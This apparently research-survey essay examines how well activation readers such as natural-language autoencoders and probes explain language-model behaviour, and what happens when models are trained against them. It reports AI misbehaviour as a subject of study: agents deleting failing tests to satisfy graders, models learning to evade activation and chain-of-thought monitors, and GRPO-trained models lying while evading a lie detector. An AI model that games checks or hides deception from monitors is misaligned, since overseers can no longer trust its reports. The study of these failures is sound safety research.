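In another case, the explanations made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool. With only the transcript, the predictor identified this default and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing it would matter. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the NLA explanations described the model as producing examples of famous streamers. With these explanations, the predictor's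 estimate fell to 0.32. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

This explanation was plausible and may have described something that Gemma represented, but it didn't identify what had caused the choice. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the readers' outputs almost always describe both the feature that an edit changes and the behaviour that results, but the transcript usually shows both already. The predictor needs the link between them. Among 479 true claims, the NLA explanations that the predictor requested stated this link for only three. Explaining every token in the transcript would have raised the share from 0.6% to 1.2%.

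Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001. The NLA mostly made the predictor predict no effect more often, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. Perhaps the predictor treated the absence of a stated link as evidence of no link.

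Readers did help in the audits of model organisms, where a secret word or hidden motive stands out because it appears in the explanations but not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is harder to spot because it is typically in the prompt already, among hundreds of other things that the explanations might also mention.

Researchers often defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses to test by other means, which would make their poor performance at judging hypotheses less important. To test this defence, Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the original NLA work, including the replies in the wrong language and the model that planned a rhyme. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models, whose training data predated that work, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at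 least six of ten attempts. The descriptions may have included helpful details because they were written by people who already knew the cause, but the result still suggests that an auditor could have found these hypotheses without reading activations.

The latent-knowledge tests by Bazzani and Mossing seem to show the opposite, since Qwen3-8B did better with NLA explanations than with the text. But those tests examine what a model represents, whereas CHIVE examines what would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B is also a weak reader of the text, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 needed the explanations less. NLA explanations might be more useful when the target is one of the most capable models, because auditors then have no stronger model to read its transcripts, but tests on Qwen can't establish this.

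CHIVE's result fits Bazzani and Mossing's suspicion that activations contain little information about what a model would do under different conditions, and so does another of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how edits would affect each model's behaviour. One might expect a model to predict its own behaviour better than the other model could if it could draw on information about its internal state, but neither did. Belinda Li and colleagues did find such an advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task, so the question remains open.

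### Models that will not explain themselves

CHIVE's predictors couldn't question the target model, but a real auditor often can. If a model would explain its behaviour when asked, a tool that reads activations may seem useful only because nobody asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. Each case had ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and a third were not trained to explain it.

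The auditor, an AI agent, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. It could have one extra source of information, either the model's own explanation or a tool's output for the same ten cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's decision, given everything else the auditor has. It measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the decision. If *I* is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. If the tool only restates the transcript, *I* is zero and an ideal auditor gains nothing. A less capable auditor might still benefit from the restatement, as Qwen may have in the latent-knowledge tests.

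The averages were as follows:

| Extra information | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the models was the best method when they explained themselves correctly. Otherwise, the only tools that helped were gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision. The best of these, relevance patching, improved accuracy by only four or five points, but the auditor became much better at identifying which fields the rule used.

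Zhong and colleagues then examined what determined the score each tool gave a field. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation depended on whether the field was part of the model's rule. For the logit lens, nearly half depended on which field was being scored, and only about 2% on whether the rule used that field. The logit lens therefore mostly showed that the model represented a field, such as a car's colour, whether or not it affected the decision.

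*Pando* suggests why CHIVE's readers failed to identify causes. From a description of an activation, an auditor can learn what information is present at one stage of a computation, but not which parts of it the later stages use. However, *Pando* doesn't test activation oracles or NLAs, its models are small, and its rules are artificial.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

A model that solves a maths problem without writing out the steps provides a better test of whether a translation tells more than the transcript, because the transcript contains only the problem and the answer. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave about 900 competition problems to three open models and told them to answer immediately. They applied a publicly released NLA to each model's activation just before the answer, then had a language model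 grade the explanations.

Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The explanations included its answer in 84% of these cases, but distinguished it from other candidates in only 42%. They contained some hint of relevant reasoning in 76% of cases and something like a coherent solution in 16%. One of the best explanations, for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

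When Gemma answered wrongly, the explanations contained hints of reasoning in only 14% of cases and a coherent line of reasoning in 1 of 78. This is a problem for auditors, who mostly want to know why a model went wrong. One would also expect this result if the NLA recovered the problem and the answer and then invented the steps, because steps that lead to a correct answer are easier to invent.

To test this possibility, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statement alone. A single invented explanation usually reconstructed the activation less accurately than the real one, but the best of ten did about as well. The real explanations may therefore contain some additional information, but their reconstruction scores don't establish that.

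The reconstructions were also too imprecise to capture the details of a calculation. In one problem, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three NLAs, the average activation across these versions was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so their FVE was below zero. Gemma's NLA still responded somewhat to the price, while Qwen's apparently did not.

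An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave the clearest sign that a reader was solving problems itself. When it received activations from the whole problem, it reliably produced a convincing solution that led to the correct answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

Steering experiments can mislead, even when they test the most promising explanation of a mistake. Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma said 561. According to the NLA, Gemma was looking for a "Carmichael" number, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest. When the researchers removed this idea from the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, Gemma answered correctly. But another Claude model guessed the same mistake without the explanation, and steering directions taken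 from other problems also produced the right answer 17% of the time. Across 65 problems, a direction derived from the problem's own explanation corrected 11 answers and one from a different problem corrected 10, so steering Gemma at all seems to have mattered more than what the explanation said.

These results come from small and medium-sized open models that could solve few of the problems. Such models may do little hidden reasoning, and they may not have reached an answer by the layer the NLAs translate. Hu and Greenblatt think better reconstruction might fix some of the failures, and would like to see the same tests run on the most capable models.

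### Claims about representation, belief and cause

If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the NLA explanations at that point mention a grader, the most modest conclusion is that the model represents the idea of a grader. The evidence for activation readers is strongest for claims of this kind, particularly when the idea appears in neither the transcript nor the question. The secret words in the Taboo game are the clearest example. For an ordinary model, auditors can check how much the activation reader adds by asking another model what it would infer from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards lack this comparison.

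The model might represent a grader without believing that one would check its work. It might represent one because the task resembles a programming competition, or because it is predicting what somebody else would think. An explanation taken after the deletion may describe the model's representation of what it has just done, which could be quite different from an intention to deceive.

Claims about belief are common in system cards, and CHIVE does not test them directly. Karvonen and colleagues give two more reasons why its result may not apply to system card audits. Most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, and a model may have clearer representations of elaborate behaviours, such as fooling a grader. Auditors also concentrate on unusually specific explanations, which may contain more information than the average explanation in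 CHIVE.

But a claim about what a model believes often matters because it suggests why the model acted. If a model gets around a restriction and an NLA indicates that it considered this legitimate, developers will find that reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it not thought so. The evidence from readers is weakest on such causal questions. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on readers' outputs as "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. For the coding agent, one could remove every reference to scoring from the task and count how often it still deletes the test. Such an experiment is harder to design when the suspected cause is, for example, an unspoken belief about being tested, because an edit that removes the belief may also change much else about the task.

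## Using a translation as a training signal

If an audit indicates that a coding agent deletes tests to please a grader, the developers will want to train the agent to stop. They could penalise deleted tests, but the agent might then learn to cheat in less visible ways. A reader would let them aim at the motive, and they could use it to train any of three things:

- Behaviour: the reader examines the activations behind each answer, and reinforcement learning gives a lower reward to answers with signs of deception.
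- Internal state: gradients pass through the reader into the target model, and training adjusts the target's weights until the reader's report improves.
- Legibility: training rewards the target when a reader can decode its activations correctly, whatever they contain.

Training a model for legibility puts no direct pressure on it to conceal anything, because this training favours an accurate report. Training the model's behaviour or internal state instead favours one particular report, such as "no deception".

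### Sending gradients through the reader

Pan and colleagues used their LatentQA decoder, which answers questions about activations, to change a target model's internal state. The developer writes a question and the answer they would like it to have, for instance "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The target model processes a prompt, the decoder receives the activations, and the loss measures how improbable the decoder finds the desired answer:

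loss = −ln P(desired answer | activations, question)

The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 when the decoder's probability for the desired answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Pan and colleagues reverse the decoder's own training by keeping the decoder fixed and passing the gradients through it to the target's activations and weights. The developer only has to describe the desired behaviour in words, without providing examples of it.

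*LatentQA* tests steering on a bias benchmark of sentence pairs, in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. Steering reduced the average gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities from 4.05 to 3.70, and the share of pairs in which the model assigned the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability from 64.3% to 60.9%. A model with no preference would score 50%, so steering removed about a quarter of the excess. The effect is small, but it appears in the model's own predictions as well as in the decoder's output. The paper also reports steering a model into behaviour that was absent from training.

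### Why the report can improve when the thought does not

The standard objection is that training favours any change that improves the report, including a change in how the model encodes a thought. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a model that is penalised for activations in its "cat" direction, so it stores the concept elsewhere and goes on thinking about cats. After training, concepts are harder to move, but the model may still reach the same thought through related concepts that the probe doesn't cover.

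An agent may also lose less reward by encoding a thought differently than by removing it. If a plan to fool the grader raises the agent's score, dropping the plan loses that reward, while encoding it differently keeps the reward and avoids the penalty. Stereotypes probably contribute much less to a model's score, so the LatentQA experiment is a fairly easy test.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and urged developers to train only on a model's outputs. Research has found that models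 can learn to evade monitors of their activations, and Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Features as Rewards* that this is a concern for their own method.

An example with invented figures shows what developers could lose. Suppose a training process gives 10% of models a hidden aim, and a reader flags 60% of those models and 4% of the others. Now suppose that training against the reader cuts its catch rate to 10% without removing any hidden aims. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

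| | Reader held out | Reader used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Hidden aim, clean result | 40 | 90 |
| No hidden aim, flagged | 36 | 36 |
| No hidden aim, clean result | 864 | 864 |
| Share of clean results with a hidden aim | 40 of 904, or about 4% | 90 of 954, or about 9% |

A clean result more than halves the developers' estimate of the risk if the reader was held out of training, but barely changes it if the model was trained against the reader. This comparison assumes that the training didn't remove any hidden aims. For a clean result to be as reassuring as one from a held-out reader, the training would have to reduce the share of models with a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.7%. That could happen, but the developers would need another test to find out.

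Developers who keep the reader out of training can also discard a flagged model and train another by a different method. The 4% figure already accounts for this selection if each new method has an independent 10% chance of producing a hidden aim. If all their methods share the same flaw, the developers will eventually accept a model that passes by luck. They will also be tempted to adjust each new method based on the last result, which is a slow form of training against the reader.

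*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* questions whether training measures and tests are so separate. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, since almost everything correlates with it to some degree. On this view, some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out for testing, and what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment later.

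### Gist and private codes

A developer who wants to train on an NLA also has to consider what makes its explanations score well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a July 2026 paper by Hiskias Dingeto, finds two ways that explanations containing false claims can pass the reconstruction test.

An explanation can score well by getting only the gist right. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, explanations from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on web text. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in these explanations with false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, while hiding its content words left only 4%, so the score depended on the general subject. An explanation of a passage about a shipwreck could therefore name the wrong ship with almost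 no effect on its score.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, even a topic the activation certainly contained showed up only 28% of the time. Probes were also about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist, so many of the missing details were probably never in the activation.

The other way is a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. To look for one, Dingeto trained small target models on invented stories with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from between the third and fourth slots. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer put her at a market with a mirror. The explanation still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name, "Mia",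 lowered it by only 0.01.

The reconstructor had evidently learned to use "market" and "mirror" as signals for something other than a market and a mirror. All five NLAs that Dingeto trained in the standard way developed such codes. Between 53% and 89% of these false claims affected the reconstruction, but only between 8% and 23% did when a separately trained reconstructor read the same explanations. True claims still affected its reconstructions, so the separate reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

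Anthropic's researchers and Denamganaï looked for private codes by rewording explanations and found none. But rewording keeps the meaning, so a code made of false claims could survive it. For example, a paraphrase of the false claim that Mia is at a market would still place her there. Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one tests for such a code more directly. Dingeto found codes in tiny models with a small fixed vocabulary, and larger NLAs may not develop them to the same extent.

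Two attempts to repair the reader's score by further training failed. The first rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose, but mainly because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, and an independent check of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto also trained the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions. The descriptions then fit the activations better because the target had discarded information that the reconstructions left out. Even newly trained probes could no longer recover that information, although the target predicted text as well as before.

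### Training the target to be legible

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. During training, small linear readers called heads receive the target's activation at one layer and try to predict these facts. Their errors count towards the target's loss:

loss = text prediction loss + *w* × head loss

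The number *w* sets the weight given to legibility. In the stories, the facts are the name, the place and the object, and the correct answers come from the text. A forest and a market, for example, are equally acceptable as long as the head predicts the right one, so hiding the place would only increase the loss.

The heads and the target learn together, so they could still develop a private code. Dingeto therefore measures legibility with new probes that were not used in training. In all five story experiments, these probes recovered the chosen facts every time, while the text prediction loss rose by only 0.001. New NLAs trained on these targets stated the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no private codes.

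To test how useful this would be to an auditor, Dingeto used probes to check the verbalizer's claims, with the probes abstaining unless they were more than 90% confident. On an ordinary target model, the probes could check 37% of the claims about the first three slots. They caught only 27 of the 733 false claims, but flagged no true claims as false. On the RECAP target, they could check 100% of the claims about these slots, and none were false. Claims about the activity and the ending still couldn't be checked, because the activation comes before either appears in the story. The rise from 37% to 100% was measured on one type of story, with one training run and one confidence threshold.

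Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a real but small language model with 160 million parameters. The heads had to detect which of 64 common content words had appeared in the preceding text. The AUROC of new probes on these words rose from about 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. Prediction loss rose by 0.010, which may be noise and corresponds to a fall of about 1% in the typical probability of the correct next token. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which corresponds to a fall of roughly 13% to 18% in that probability, so making many concepts legible can make the model's predictions considerably worse.

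An NLA trained on the modified Pythia still conveyed only part of what the probes could read. About 44% of the words it listed as being in the text were there, compared with 6% for an ordinary Pythia. The probes checked the NLA's claims more reliably than the NLA made them. They caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims they flagged were false. They also remained accurate when Dingeto altered explanations to include the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on the modified model and 0.51, roughly chance, on the ordinary one.

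Legibility training can be gamed too. In one experiment with 512 words, a head lowered its loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is usually correct for rare words. Only a check with new, independent probes showed that nothing extra had become readable. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed the problem.

The gains also disappeared quickly. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the heads, most of the extra legibility was gone, and by 2,000 steps little remained. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. Since developers fine-tune models extensively after the initial training, they would have to keep training for legibility throughout.

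Nobody has shown that RECAP works on a large model. The Qwen experiments only tested an existing NLA, and the largest model Dingeto trained with RECAP is tiny by current standards. Words the heads did not cover became no easier to monitor. The readable copy of a fact may also play no part in the model's behaviour, which might depend on another representation instead. Replacing the activation at the layer that the heads read hardly changed Pythia's behaviour.

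The choice of facts is an even greater limitation for alignment, because RECAP needs the correct answer for every training example. Developers usually can't tell whether a model intends to deceive a grader, though they can easily check whether a text contains the word "grader". They might get some labels from model organisms, but they would then have to hope that legibility generalised to aims nobody had planted.

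### Rewards from a frozen reader

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims. They try to avoid the standard objection by using probes that read a different copy of the model from the one being trained. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in an answer, and the model then maintains, retracts or corrects each one. Another set scores the retractions and corrections, and these scores contribute to the reward.

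The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text, so the reward doesn't change if the trained model moves its concept of truth to another direction. The trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text. Two further scores, for legibility and for staying on topic, make it harder to get a high reward with strange text that the probes wrongly score highly.

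With the whole system, the model hallucinated 58% less than the original. Of this, 10 percentage points came from changes in the model's ordinary writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to make the rest of the answer more cautious. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose among them. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, hallucinated roughly 30% less, so much of the benefit came from using probes while the model was running.

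The model didn't seem to learn to evade the probes during training. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't just avoiding claims. Choosing corrections from the trained model's own activations worked as well as using the frozen copy's. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers using web search, but it had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent errors it makes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might eventually lead the model to evade the probes.

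The method's main advantage is its low cost. The researchers estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But a frozen copy can evaluate only what the trained model has written. If the trained model acquires a hidden aim, the copy won't have it, and reading the copy's activations may reveal nothing about it. The method is therefore better suited to correcting false statements than to removing the motives that auditors look for.

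### When lying pays

Freezing the reader isn't enough if training rewards falsehoods that the reader misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately created this situation. In one of their 65,000 examples, an AI system knows from an internal log that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. A finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the AI can either disclose the incident or deny it.

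The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to detect such lies, then used it to help label examples for further training. An honest answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them. If the probe catches a fraction *t* of lies, whatever the model does, a lie is worth on average

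2 × (1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

Honesty then gets a higher average reward than lying whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. If it catches 80%, the average reward for a lie is −0.4. But a model that learns to tell only the lies the probe misses can get 2 each time, so a high average catch rate may not be enough.

The choice of training algorithm therefore matters. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind some NLAs, learns from the model's own answers. In some conditions, it produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and evaded the detector. It produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it has less opportunity to discover lies that evade the detector. At realistic detection rates, its models lied less than 25% of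 the time.

These results don't justify a general ban on this kind of training or general confidence in it. Cundy and Gleave could measure honesty because the correct answer was always in the prompt. A developer without such answers could see only that the detector had stopped raising alarms, which would happen whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the detector.

### Keeping some readers for the test

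Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for a broader use of interpretability in training. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate will learn both the maths and the style, though developers may want only the maths. Removing the direction for pirate style from each weight update fails, because training on the data still rewards the style, so the model learns to express it another way. Goodfire wants to identify what each example would teach the model, then choose which of those things it learns, without working against gradient descent. It claims that some of its methods have remained effective under substantial training pressure, but says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

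Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, while activation oracles and AI agents with more time could examine the finished model. This would work only if training against one tool leaves the others reliable. The tools may all depend on similar features of the activations, and Goodfire concedes that this limits how independent they can be. Researchers could measure the problem by taking model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, training them against one tool, and checking how well the others still detect the flaw.

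Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but defends a different design, inspired by the human brain, in which one component stores beliefs, another stores desires, and the two learn separately. A reader examines the beliefs, and the resulting reward changes only the desires. Training then has no direct way to rewrite a belief so that the reader fails to detect it. Byrnes later added that if the system happens to form a deceptive plan that the reader fails to detect, the reward can still reinforce it. Current language models have no such division, so the proposal is a direction for research rather than a method developers could apply now.

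### What laboratories say they do

Reserving interpretability for testing has support at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses using interpretability as a test set in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and the company's pre-release audits with NLAs fit that approach. This describes an intended use, which is weaker than a commitment never to train on a reader's output.

OpenAI has a comparable rule for written reasoning. As of September 2026, the graders that score its models during training have no access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Earlier work at OpenAI illustrates why. Cundy and Gleave recount that when Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model changed its reasoning so that the monitor no longer reacted. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes this direct pressure, but some indirect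 pressure remains because rewards for the final answer still change the weights that produce the reasoning. Activations would be under the same indirect pressure even if developers kept every reader out of training.

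## Knowledge with no ready human words

A reader can fail even when nobody has trained a model against it, because it has to answer in human language. The target model may use a concept that people lack, or it may hold information in a form that it never expresses in words. When Christiano and colleagues described ontology mismatch in 2021, such a model was hypothetical. Chess provides a real example, because engines have long played better than any person and strong players' games are a good record of what people know.

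### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero system learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search tries out continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

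They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they take a position and compare the continuation AlphaZero prefers with a worse one from the same search. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more active throughout that plan. The researchers therefore look for a list of weights *v* that satisfies

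*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of the worse one. Among the lists that qualify, they choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most entries to zero.

Suppose the activations at two steps are (3, 2, 1) and (4, 0, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1) in the worse one. If the preferred continuation must score at least 2 points higher at each step, the smallest list of weights that works is (1, 0, 0), which gives scores of 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. Without a minimum difference, a list of zeros would qualify. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

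This procedure needs no human labels, but it could easily turn up ideas people already know. The researchers therefore used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

To filter for teachability, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and chose a student that picked the finished AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also did better on the random positions, so the training may have partly improved their chess in general.

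To measure novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a limited number of basic directions, taken either from grandmasters' games or from AlphaZero's:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Passing shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player might still understand the idea and rarely use it.

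### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
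| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The improvement is impressive for players who were already so strong, but there were only four of them, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero puzzles. The players may simply have learned to expect a surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who already look for such moves.

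Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. For each concept, the method produces a direction and some example positions, but no description in words. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakens Black's king enough to justify giving up the queen later. In another for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues can describe each plan, but they concede it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

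The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some of a machine's knowledge from examples. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge can't be put into words, because the researchers did not train a reader to describe it. The filters also kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of positions, so they would have removed concepts too complicated to teach this way.

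### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes more generally that people should coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. Been Kim also worked with Schut on the AlphaZero study.

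*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The method adds one token to the model's vocabulary and puts it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". The training examples pair these requests with answers that share a property, such as being a single sentence long. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding, so the embedding has to capture whatever the answers have in common.

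The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Training had included no definitions, yet Gemma said the word for incorrect answers meant incomplete or meaningless ones, "like a digital shrug". Another model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into descriptions. To test these, the researchers put them into the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

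| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, but the test measures only their effect on Gemma's answers. The description for incorrect answers, for example, was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the new word meant.

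Some synonyms that worked for models made no sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request lowered the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. A reader that used "lack" in this sense could be accurate and still mislead everyone who read its text. Paraphrasing the text might expose the problem, unless the paraphrasing model shares the association.

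Most of these properties are ordinary human concepts, so the experiment mainly tests teaching from people to machines. One exception was the property of being more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when given a new word for this property and 28% when given five examples. People can use the word to ask for such answers, but they still have to work out what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

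### Information outside the model's own words

A model may also have a good word for something and not use that word in a computation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a Claude model's activations into the parts the model could readily put into words and the rest.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a layer's activation and calculates how a small change in each entry would alter the model's final activations, at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a matrix *J* for the layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

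token scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the activation and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. Averaging over many prompts picks out the model's general readiness to output a word, rather than an activation's effect in one particular text.

Each token has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with a combination of at most about 25 of these directions and treat the result as the activation's verbalizable part. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

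To test whether the verbalizable part of a representation had a special role, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped parts of its representation of one item for those of another. Swapping only the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5%, although the remainder contained about 93% of the concept's variance.

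The verbalizable part also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 two-step problems, swapping the verbalizable part of the unstated step produced the corresponding new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from rebuilding the verbalizable part.

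The results were different for more routine processing. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage after the same replacement, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the reported length to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

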